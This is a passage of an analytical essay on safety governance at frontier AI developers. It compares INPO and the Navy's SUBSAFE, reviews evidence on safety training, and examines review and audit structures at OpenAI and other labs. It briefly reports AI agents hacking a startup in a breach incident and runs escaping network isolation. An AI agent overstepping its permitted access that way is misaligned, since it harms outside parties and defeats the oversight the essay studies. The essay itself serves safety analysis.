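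OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint reports that it was also working with more outside evaluators and improving live monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Pauses are expensive, and OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, so the reply is more than public relations. But it answers only part of the complaint, because a company that pauses after something has gone wrong is still fixing problems as they arise, and Robinson's point was that it should have people who can anticipate them.

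Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he had led transparency work on the safety team. That job gave him first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI prepares a launch, but not of nuclear plants, whose history is less flattering than his comparison implies.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent it a signal to close. The operators trusted the light and assumed the valve had closed, much as the manager of the practice network trusted the label. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

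The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt every company that owned a reactor. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science article by Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve how its members ran their plants.

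Joseph Rees tells INPO's early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the electricity companies, any one of which could ruin the others by having an accident. Rees traces much of the danger to habits that managers had brought from coal-fired power stations, where it made sense to run equipment hard and mend it when it broke. INPO set out to replace these habits with those of the US Navy's nuclear programme. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and many of his staff were also navy veterans. The navy had taught them to follow written procedures exactly, drill constantly for emergencies, and hold a named person responsible for each piece of equipment.

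INPO also gave these people a way to inspect the plants. Roughly every two years it sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' reactors, who are hard to mislead because they do the same jobs themselves. The team spends about two weeks watching people operate and maintain the plant, and INPO then grades it. INPO handles training separately. Each plant has to satisfy an accrediting board that its courses teach operators what their jobs require, and the board can put a weak programme on probation.

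The public does not see the grades, but by Rees's account, chief executives learn how each other's plants have scored at a private annual meeting. The head of a badly run company therefore has to sit among people whose businesses he is putting at risk. The industry's mutual insurer adds a financial reason to improve, since it requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

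Even so, a determined company could ignore INPO for years. INPO repeatedly criticised Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left in 1988. Rees regards the regulator as essential to INPO's influence, because a company that ignored its peers knew that the government could close its plant.

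American reactors became more reliable. The average reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, reactors' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible to about 90%. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, staff gained experience, and every operator of a commercial reactor had joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked market competition and the merging of plant ownership to a roughly 10% improvement in operating performance, so some of the later gains probably came from the profit motive.

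Reliability is not quite the same as safety, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the regulator had both visited during the years when the damage was building up. INPO's record supports the view that experienced outsiders with leverage can improve an industry, but it does not show that they reliably find the worst problem.

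### How far the comparison with AI goes

Bhardwaj thinks that AI developers are now hostages of each other too. He proposes that they evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely, agree on capabilities that nobody should build, and let independent auditors check that they comply. He accepts that rivals could use the arrangement as a cartel or for publicity. His view that it would work only with public authority behind it fits what happened at Peach Bottom.

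The academic literature comparing AI with nuclear technology is mostly about topics other than safety engineering. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four groups. Three concern the technology's early years, military strategy and international agreements. The fourth concerns domestic safety regulation, and she finds it quite optimistic. Its recommendations include setting acceptable levels of risk and defining reportable incidents in advance, and building a strong safety culture inside the developers.

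Hatz also lists the differences between AI and nuclear technology that scholars raise most often. AI is software rather than physical material, it changes faster, private companies control it, outsiders find it hard to verify, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Some of these differences matter much less when AI is compared with nuclear power stations rather than bombs. Inspectors can hardly count every copy of a model, but a visitor can watch whether the engineer on call is able to stop a training run at three in the morning. The speed of change matters more, because a visit every two years suits a reactor that stays much the same for decades, whereas a developer may release several models between visits.

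Competition is probably a bigger obstacle. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they lost nothing by telling another company how to maintain a pump. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer visiting from a rival might take home ideas worth a lot of money. Hatz cites research by Ding on nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its Cold War rivals, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Khlaaf answers that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still gain access to their systems. She is right that secrecy need not keep out independent inspectors, and agreements with outside assessors are a step toward letting them in. But the need to protect secrets is still a good reason not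 to use a competitor's staff.

AI developers are also less hostage to one another's accidents than nuclear operators were. Another reactor accident in 1980 might have closed every plant in the country, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. After an AI incident, customers who lose faith in one developer can switch to a rival the same week, so the rival may even gain. A sufficiently bad accident would still hurt every developer, but executives have less reason to care about small failures at other companies, which are the failures INPO wanted its members to learn from.

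The nuclear navy matters most for hiring, because INPO's recruits had spent years there running reactors under a strict safety regime before moving to other reactors. AI developers have no equivalent to recruit from. Nearly everyone who knows frontier models well learned about them at companies like the one hiring them, while people with decades of experience in safety-critical work gained it on other technologies. A developer has to bring the two groups together and hope they learn from each other, which INPO never had to do on the same scale.

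Successful recruits might even make some risks worse. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A company that hires a respected nuclear engineer may feel ready to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Her effect on the company's safety then depends on whether she can also delay a release.

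### How imported specialists lose influence

Suppose a developer hires an engineer who has spent fifteen years reviewing safety at a nuclear plant. In her second week, she asks who can confirm that an agent no longer has its passwords after it finishes a task. The researchers answer politely, but they notice that she does not know how reinforcement learning works. When she later asks for a two-day delay to check, one of them explains that models are different from reactors. The difference may not matter for passwords, but the other people in the room cannot easily tell, and his famous papers give his opinion more weight. She gradually stops raising points that she would have pressed at the plant.

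A lack of standing would matter less if she had authority. At the plant, work could not continue past certain points until she or a colleague had signed. At the developer, she is only an adviser. When she believes from experience that a run should stop, her contract allows her only to comment in a document, and a product manager with a launch date decides how much weight to give her objection. INPO's evaluators were in a similar position at Peach Bottom until the regulator intervened, even though they were former reactor operators whose technical knowledge nobody could dismiss.

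Even when people accept an outside expert's advice, they can change its meaning by putting it into the company's terms. Suppose an expert warns that leftover passwords an AI agent can use are a hazard. Her colleagues already have a process for failed evaluations, so they record her concern as a possible failure and write a test for it. The agent passes because it doesn't misuse the passwords during the test, and somebody closes the item, though the passwords still work. Her colleagues can honestly say that they acted on her advice, but they tested the agent's behaviour when her concern was its access.

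This is still a prediction, because so few people of this kind are on record at AI developers. A company could test it with little effort by checking whether the last ten concerns its outside recruits raised led to changes in the system or only in the paperwork. It could also give the engineer power to stop a narrow class of work, such as runs that have access to live passwords, and pair her with a researcher who can explain how the agent works and vouch for her when she is right. The researcher would also learn to ask the questions she would ask, which would help in meetings she cannot attend.

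## Safety training for staff

An experienced safety engineer can attend only so many meetings, so her colleagues have to learn some of what she knows, usually through a course. A company can give a course to thousands of people in a month and show a regulator a list of who passed, but its value depends on what staff do differently afterward.

Safety training can change what staff know, what they can do, what they do at work and how often harm occurs, and it can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. For example, an engineer who launches runs on the practice network may learn in a course that the label on a configuration file proves nothing about the network. She may also learn to find an open connection when an instructor hides one in a practice file. She still may not look for one on a Friday evening, when her team has waited all day for the run to start. Even if she always looks,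 harm becomes rarer only if open connections were causing it and her check can find them. Knowledge is the easiest of the four to measure, since it takes only a quiz.

"Training" covers several activities. An awareness course tells people about a danger, usually through videos and a quiz that everyone repeats each year. A skills course has them practise a task, such as drawing the control structure of a system they run. In an emergency drill, staff rehearse something they rarely have to do, such as stopping every copy of a misbehaving agent. Ideally, the drill is timed and uses the real equipment. Team training teaches people who work together how to brief each other, hand over work and challenge a colleague who is about to make a mistake. Team training is easy to confuse with team building, in which colleagues get to know each other and clarify their roles. In the Association for Psychological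 Science's *Does Team Training Save Lives?*, the psychologist Eduardo Salas calls team building the largest human-resources intervention in the world, although research has found that it improves performance little or not at all.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Some of the best evidence on awareness training comes from studies of phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks someone into clicking a link or giving up a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California, through eight rounds of fake phishing emails in 2023. Anyone who clicked the link in an email failed that round.

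All employees had to take a yearly online security course, with videos and quizzes focused on this kind of trickery. On average, 83.7% were up to date when an email arrived. Those who had taken the course in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This part of the study was not an experiment and had no group that had never taken the course, so the researchers would have missed a benefit that never faded. They assumed any benefit would fade because, in earlier studies, scores on security quizzes rose after training and fell back within months.

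The medical centre did randomise another kind of training, given just after people make the mistake. It assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked saw a page of advice, which was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them. Those who clicked in the fifth group saw only an error message. The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Chance alone would rarely produce that difference, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about holiday policy, and the trained groups did about as badly on that one as the untrained group. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

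More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed the material in only 24% of visits. Staff who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because staff who finished the static version showed no such improvement. But an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish, so the staff who did so may have been more careful to begin with.

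Ho and colleagues also describe a trial by Lain and colleagues at another large organisation, in which trained staff failed phishing tests more often than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again. The benefit may therefore come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

### Surgical teams in the veterans' hospitals

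A programme for surgical teams had much better results, though the evidence comes from a weaker kind of study. The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs 153 hospitals, began training its surgical teams nationwide in 2006. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together. They learned crew resource management, a method from aviation in which crew members share information and question each other regardless of rank. Each hospital then had to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, guided by a checklist. Over the following year, the programme's staff telephoned each team four times to coach it and ask how the changes were going.

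*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) used records of 182,409 operations to compare 74 hospitals that received medical team training with 34 that had not yet received it. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% over a year in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others, where the drop was small enough to be chance. Adjusted for differences between patients, the rate fell from 17 to 14 deaths per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others.

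The two groups finished with similar death rates, so part of the result may reflect the tendency of hospitals to improve after a bad year. The hospitals also did not train in random order, because regional directors ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were. When the researchers compared hospitals with similar starting points, the decline in deaths was still about 50% greater with training. Deaths fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations for every quarter a hospital spent in the programme. Hospitals that held more briefings also improved more, although staff reported the briefings themselves and nobody audited the reports. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011), a later analysis, found improvements in surgical complications too.

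The briefings probably explain much of the difference from San Diego. Employees there who had read about phishing went back to the same inbox and had to remember the advice on their own, with no cue that the next email called for it. Nurses in the veterans' hospitals had a set time before the operation to raise concerns, and everyone in the room could tell if the team skipped it. During these briefings, teams discovered that a patient was on blood thinners or needed clearance from a heart specialist while there was still time to act.

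However, the two studies are hard to compare. One counted clicks and the other counted deaths, and the small effect comes from the randomised trial, the design less likely to exaggerate. The surgical study also had no group that did only the training or only the briefings, so it is impossible to tell how much the day of classroom training contributed.

Research on team training in general is also favourable. *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (Salas and colleagues, 2008) combined 93 results covering 2,650 teams and found a correlation of 0.39 between training and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Training was similarly correlated with what teams knew and how well they worked together. The benefit depended on what the training covered, how large the team was and whether its membership was stable, so a developer that reshuffles its teams for each new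 model can't assume it would get the average result. The Association for Psychological Science's *How To Build A Better Team?* discusses a 2017 review of controlled studies and concludes that active learning is likely to work better than lectures.

Performing a task well does not necessarily prevent harm. Studies of teamwork training often fail to report changes in behaviour or clinical outcomes, according to a summary of *Medical team training and coaching in the Veterans Health Administration* (Neily, Mills and Lee, 2010), an early report on the surgical programme.

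### Staff who think the rules are for someone else

Many people at an AI company work on systems that seem harmless to them, and they may not think safety training concerns them, however much of it they attend. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy and other harms to people. Between April and November 2023, the researchers sat in on meetings and working sessions and interviewed staff, for a total of about 22 hours of observation.

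Nahar and colleagues studied an organisation whose governance team had written templates and training modules, explained their purpose and coached people individually. The data scientists still did the minimum. One filled in the part of a form about data sources, which helped with her immediate task, but skipped the part about fairness. Another team completed its forms after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had led staff to see responsible AI as a matter of race and gender, so people whose projects involved neither felt excused. They studied only this organisation and were not allowed to record what people said.

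To address this, the researchers showed people stories of harm their own systems could cause. A program built on a language model takes a description of a project and lists people it could affect, including some its developers would probably overlook. It then invents stories of harm to those people, replaces predictable stories with more surprising ones, makes them concrete and severe, and picks the two worst. In one story, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

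To test the stories, the researchers analysed sessions with 29 practitioners. They had advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general, because mentioning responsible AI would have attracted people who already cared about it. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project twice, first without help and then with stories. Some received the new stories, while others received plainer ones of similar length that a language model had written from a single instruction.

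| Average per participant | Plain stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the task without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the task with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation and thought the field posed very little risk to society, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. The participant at first found the new stories very implausible, but later conceded that a model could become too closely fitted to English.

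These are large differences for such a small trial, but the way the researchers counted categories favoured the new stories. Their taxonomy of harms had also helped to generate those stories, so participants who only repeated the harms on the screen would seem to be thinking more broadly. The extra minutes may include confusion as well as thought, and a researcher was present throughout. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants and received nine replies. All six who had read the new stories described changes, such as stricter checks on training data, while none of the three who had read the plain ones reported any specific change. With so few replies, all self-reported, the follow-up does not show that the stories change what people do at work.

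The method has another drawback: its severe and surprising stories suit people who have stopped listening, but safety engineering mistakes can be as mundane as a wrong label on a configuration file. A developer's own near misses might be better material, because engineers can hardly dismiss an incident as far-fetched if it recently happened to a nearby team.

### What developers disclose

AI developers reveal little about how they train their staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, includes regular training for employees and contractors. The training appears in a short entry on insider threats, next to staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity, so it is probably about security rather than finding hazards in a training run. OpenAI does not disclose how long the training lasts, what it covers, whether staff must pass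 a test or whether anyone measures the results. The framework describes a plan for responding to safety incidents but does not mention drills.

Anthropic said a little more about drills in the October 2024 version of its policy, which committed the company to run exercises for incidents such as a security breach involving model weights. Neither document reports any effect of training or drills on what staff do. Microsoft has made security training compulsory, but requiring staff to attend doesn't show that the training works. In nuclear power, an accrediting board at least checks that a plant's courses match the work.

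The omission of drills is probably the more serious gap, because people can't learn to handle a rare emergency from their ordinary work. However fast OpenAI's Control Room is, only a drill would show how long a tired engineer takes to tell it to stop a run, and whether she knows she is allowed to. No trial of such drills at an AI developer is available, so the case for them rests on this reasoning and the example of organisations such as the nuclear navy.

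A developer could fairly easily test whether its training works. In *Lesson from the VA's Team Training Program* (2011), Neily, Mills and Paull explain that they planned a thorough evaluation of the surgical programme because there was little evidence that team training helped in health care. A developer could train its teams in batches and compare the trained teams with those still waiting. It could also choose the order at random, which the veterans' hospitals did not do. Serious incidents are too rare for such a comparison to show a difference, but it could easily show whether trained engineers test the network more often before a launch.

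### Everyone has passed, and the error comes back

Suppose a run labelled "isolated" reaches the internet, and the developer makes all 300 of its engineers take a course on checking configuration files, which they all pass. Three months later another run reaches the internet in the same way, and the engineer who launched it had scored full marks on the course quiz. Her manager may well think first of sending her on the course again.

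A single recurrence does not prove that the course was useless, since there might have been four without it, but the manager can find out where it fell short. The quiz shows that the engineer knew the rule. To check whether she can apply it, he can give her a file with a hidden connection. If she finds the connection, he needs to know what engineers do on ordinary days, which the launch records should show. Perhaps they tested the network before only one launch in eight, because the test takes twenty minutes and nobody's schedule allows for it. Repeating the course would then tell people what they already know. Or perhaps nearly everyone ran the test and it missed the open route, as a simple web request could miss a route through DNS. In that case, the engineers followed a course that taught the wrong test.

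Or the engineers may be careful but launch a great many runs. If they remember the test 99 times in 100 and launch 400 runs a month, they will still forget it about four times a month. Even a low error rate can cause trouble in a large organisation. In the phishing study, about 90 of the 4,931 people who received the least successful email still fell for it, and a real attacker may need to fool only one. Having the launch program run the test automatically would prevent these lapses. Engineers would still need some training, mainly so that when the program blocks a run, they understand why and call someone instead of looking for a way around it.

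Managers may still prefer the course because it is cheap, delays no launch and gives everyone a certificate. It also shifts the blame to the engineer. Before the course, the company had failed to warn her, but afterwards it can say she ignored a warning, even though the launch program hasn't changed. Her manager may sincerely believe this if he knows only about his own team. If five teams each make the same mistake once, each manager will see one careless engineer, and only someone who reads all five teams' records is likely to notice that the launch program needs changing.

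## Central review of safety decisions

Central review is the examination of safety decisions by a person or group outside the team that does the work. A company needs it to find mistakes that teams share, because a manager has little reason to read other teams' records. Most frontier developers describe some form of central review in their frameworks, but the term can mean anything from a committee that can stop a release to a vice-president who skims a summary the night before.

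Five properties account for most of the difference. Suppose an engineer wants to start the practice-network run whose configuration file has the wrong label, and a reviewer must check it first.

1. Where the reviewer sits. If she reports to the person whose launch is already late, she has a reason to be quick.
2. What she can see. From the request form she can learn only that someone has marked the run "isolated". With access to the network she could test it.
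3. When she looks. An early review misses anything that changes before the run starts.
4. Whether she advises or can block. An adviser writes a comment and hopes that someone acts on it. If she can block, the run waits until she agrees.
5. Who can overrule her. Somebody always can, if only the board, but it matters whether that person has to give reasons and whether anyone else finds out.

A weakness in one property can cancel a strength in another. For example, a reviewer who could block any run but saw only request forms would have approved this one.

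### OpenAI's chain from test report to board

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a decision to release a model involves the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then the company's leadership, and then a board committee if it chooses to step in. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. But the April 2025 version is probably still in force, because OpenAI applied it to its Astra model on 1 September and the posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement.

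OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, major changes to how it deploys an existing model, and agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only employees will use them. In unclear cases, the advisory group decides whether a model is covered. The group considers only severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so someone else would handle a case such as an agent deleting a customer's archive. For its legal duties, OpenAI uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

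Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a dangerous level, but the scores alone are not decisive because the advisory group also considers the quality of the tests. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for further investigation, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out the dangerous capability.

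If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the harm could occur, match each one with safeguards, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

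The recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of the board can demand reports, reverse his decision or order a different course.

The committee formally has the strongest power in the chain, but a model can be released without its approval. It may therefore learn of a bad decision only after customers have the model, and withdrawing the model does not undo what people have already done with it. The advisory group sees the evidence in time, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one year and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Members who often object therefore depend on the leadership they have frustrated to reappoint them.

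An advisory group has some advantages. A chief executive who has to sign for the risk himself cannot shift responsibility to a committee, and advisers may be franker when they don't have to own the decision. OpenAI also lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for highly sensitive information, so quite a few people could find out if Altman overruled the group. But OpenAI does not publish how often he has done so, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group has persuaded him to change his mind or has learned to avoid recommendations he would reject.

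The framework also had no standard for safeguards at Critical, its highest risk level. It had only a rule that development would halt until one existed, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, in cybersecurity, and described the safeguards this required. The standard and the model seem to have arrived at about the same time. Reviewers are in a better position when the standard is written before a model needs to meet it.

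Under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, training runs now face a stricter check than releases, and any one of three senior people can veto a run. A month earlier, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, described a block that was already in use. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports her saying that staff had to bring training runs up to the new requirements, and that however long this took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

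### How other developers arrange it

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve a decision about a capability threshold, and they informed the board before going ahead. The February 2026 version added Risk Reports every three to six months. For some of these reports, outside experts read nearly all of the text and publish their criticism.

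The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has staff write a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level. General release must wait until an internal governance body finds the case adequate. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), a leadership team can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. Microsoft also leaves the final decision to executives.

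| | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (2024, with 2026 additions) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the reviewer sits | Senior staff whom the leadership appoints | A senior executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils on safety and compliance | The leadership team itself |
| What it sees | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | The same, plus Risk Reports | Response plans and safety cases | Test results and a risk assessment |
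| When it looks | Before release, and at times during development | Before release, and every three to six months | When a model nears a threshold, and before general release | During development and before release |
| Advises or blocks | Advises | Can block, because both people must approve | Can block | Can block |
| Who can overrule it | The chief executive, then a board committee | The board | Not stated | Not stated |

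These descriptions cover written rules, and a blocking power can mean little in practice. Meta's leadership team can block a release because it is also the body that decides on releases, so no separate body reviews its decisions. Google DeepMind's councils look stronger, but the company does not publish their votes, and outsiders cannot tell whether the councils have ever found a safety case inadequate.

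Anthropic's officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan understands models very well, and few colleagues could intimidate him. But he was in an awkward position, because he helped lead the work he had the power to stop and presumably wanted to see his own research finished.

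### A submarine programme with three separate powers

At all four companies, people who care about the launch date have a large say in whether the safety evidence is good enough. The US Navy separated these responsibilities after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during deep-diving trials on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably burst and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not resurface. That year the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in.

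Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, describes the programme in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A programme manager is responsible for the budget and schedule. A technical authority, made up of engineers, sets the requirements and decides whether a departure from them is acceptable. A safety and quality assurance office checks that the work meets the requirements and that there is evidence to prove it. The manager can choose among the options the engineers have approved but cannot lower the standard to save time.

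Suppose a shipyard finds, two weeks before sea trials, that the inspection record for a weld is missing. The manager wants to sail on time, and the welder is sure he did the job properly. The welder's word does not count, because SUBSAFE accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, a statement of fact that someone can verify from an observation, a measurement or a test. The technical authority decides which new test would make up for the missing record. The assurance office, which is not responsible for the schedule, withholds the certificate until it has the result.

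The Navy made the assurance office an independent organisation only in 1985, after a review of whether discipline had slipped. In its audits after that, the office found discrepancies in work that shipyards had thought was in order.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. Sources differ on whether SUBSAFE covered her. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that she was not SUBSAFE-certified, and by his account the programme has never lost a submarine. Other accounts treat her as part of the programme, because the Navy intended to bring its existing submarines up to the new standard and had put off much of her safety work to get her back to sea sooner. Nobody has established why she sank, so the postponed work may not have contributed. But if those accounts are right,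 the Navy had a good standard and chose which submarines had to meet it based on its schedule. An AI developer could easily do the same by deciding that an urgent model falls outside its safety framework.

The practice network shows how the design might carry over. The head of the training run would control the date. A separate group of engineers would define what "isolated" means and approve any exception. An assurance office would require the result of a connection test instead of accepting the label on the file. None of this needs much new science. A technical authority for alignment is much harder to imagine, because nobody can yet write the requirements. SUBSAFE was also deliberately narrow, and its engineers could be strict about hulls and valves partly because they left everything else to others.

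### What an internal auditor would check

A review board considers one model at a time, using documents prepared by others. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2025), Jonas Schuett proposes that developers also have internal auditors check whether their risk management works as a whole. Internal auditors are employees who examine how a company manages its risks and report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. Large companies in other industries have had them for decades. In Schuett's model, borrowed from the auditing profession, the teams that build a product manage its risks, specialists advise and challenge those teams, and the auditors tell the directors whether both groups are doing their jobs.

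OpenAI's advisory group assesses whether the safeguards described in a report are good enough. An auditor could check, for the last ten releases, whether staff had tested the version that customers received, whether the group had enough time to read the report, and whether the safeguards it recommended were still switched on a month later. She could also find an item about leftover passwords that had been marked closed and try one of the passwords to see if it still works. Much of this doesn't require expertise in AI, because the auditor doesn't have to judge how dangerous the model is.

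OpenAI has assigned its advisory group to oversee adherence to the framework. This is close to an auditor's job, but the group also takes part in the decisions, so it would be checking its own work. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for an outside party to review, roughly once a year, whether the company had followed its main procedural commitments. This is closer to Schuett's proposal, although an outsider who visits once a year is less likely than an employee to hear that something is wrong.

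Schuett expects an internal audit function to find ineffective risk management and give the board a more accurate picture of it. He acknowledges that audits create friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits work only if the auditors are good enough to spot bad practices. His case rests mainly on what well-run companies do elsewhere, and it would be stronger with evidence that auditors prevent disasters, since banks had plenty of them before the 2008 financial crisis. Still, he claims only that developers should not skip an obvious first step, and that seems right. Without an auditor, OpenAI's board committee learns about the company's safety work largely from the leadership it is supposed to oversee.

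### OpenAI puts safety under research

Schuett wants auditors to be independent of management, but in 2026 OpenAI moved its safety staff into the same organisation as the researchers they check. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a July memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who would hold the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

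OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about what happened to the company's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025) and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic soon afterwards. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, which OpenAI denied, saying the team remained. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. They may be more compatible than they sound, since a company can move most of a team's members to other groups and keep the team's name. Outsiders would learn more from knowing who now writes the Capabilities Reports and whether that person's manager is also responsible for finishing the model.

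The merger is a hard case because each side has a respectable argument. The argument for closeness runs roughly as follows:

1. Many dangerous choices come early in training. This is well supported. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the point that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.
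2. People who work beside the researchers hear about these choices sooner and understand them better. This is likely, although a reviewer with good access to the records could learn a lot without sharing a manager with anyone.
3. Researchers listen to colleagues more readily than to inspectors. Most people who have worked in a large organisation would believe this, but no study of an AI developer has tested it.
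4. A leader who runs both research and safety can act without negotiating. Glaese's hold on training workloads is an example. But the same authority would also let her wave a workload through.

The argument for independence starts from the deadline:

1. People responsible for a deadline tend to read doubtful evidence in its favour. Few would dispute this, and honest people do it without noticing.
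2. Reviewers who depend on such a person for promotion will hold back. This varies with the person. Glaese may well reward those who object, but a company cannot count on her successor to do so.
3. A separate reporting line removes the dependence. This is the weakest premise, because at OpenAI the lines still meet at the chief executive, who wants the launch as much as anyone. Separating safety from research moves the conflict up a level, and only the board is beyond his reach.
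4. Independent reviewers can still find out what they need. This is true only if the company gives them access, and the researchers may tell them less than they would tell a colleague.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they seem, because closeness mainly helps people build safeguards, while judging them calls for independence. An engineer who designs better monitoring should probably sit with the people whose runs she monitors, but whoever decides whether the monitoring is good enough should not work for the person waiting to start the run. The problem at OpenAI is that Heidecke's organisation did both jobs. According to Stan, Heidecke's work covered alignment and the training of model behaviour, as well as the preparedness evaluations that test for dangerous capabilities. Unless OpenAI has moved those evaluations elsewhere, the advisory group now depends on reports from people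 whose manager also runs research.

It would be unfair to call the merger a simple demotion of safety. A month later, according to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring was adding about 20% to the computing it needed, and a research leader who did not care about safety would be unlikely to accept that. The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence against the new structure because it happened in the same month as the merger, too soon for the structure to have made a difference. A fairer test would come if an evaluation went badly in the week before a launch that Glaese herself wanted.

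### Assessors from outside

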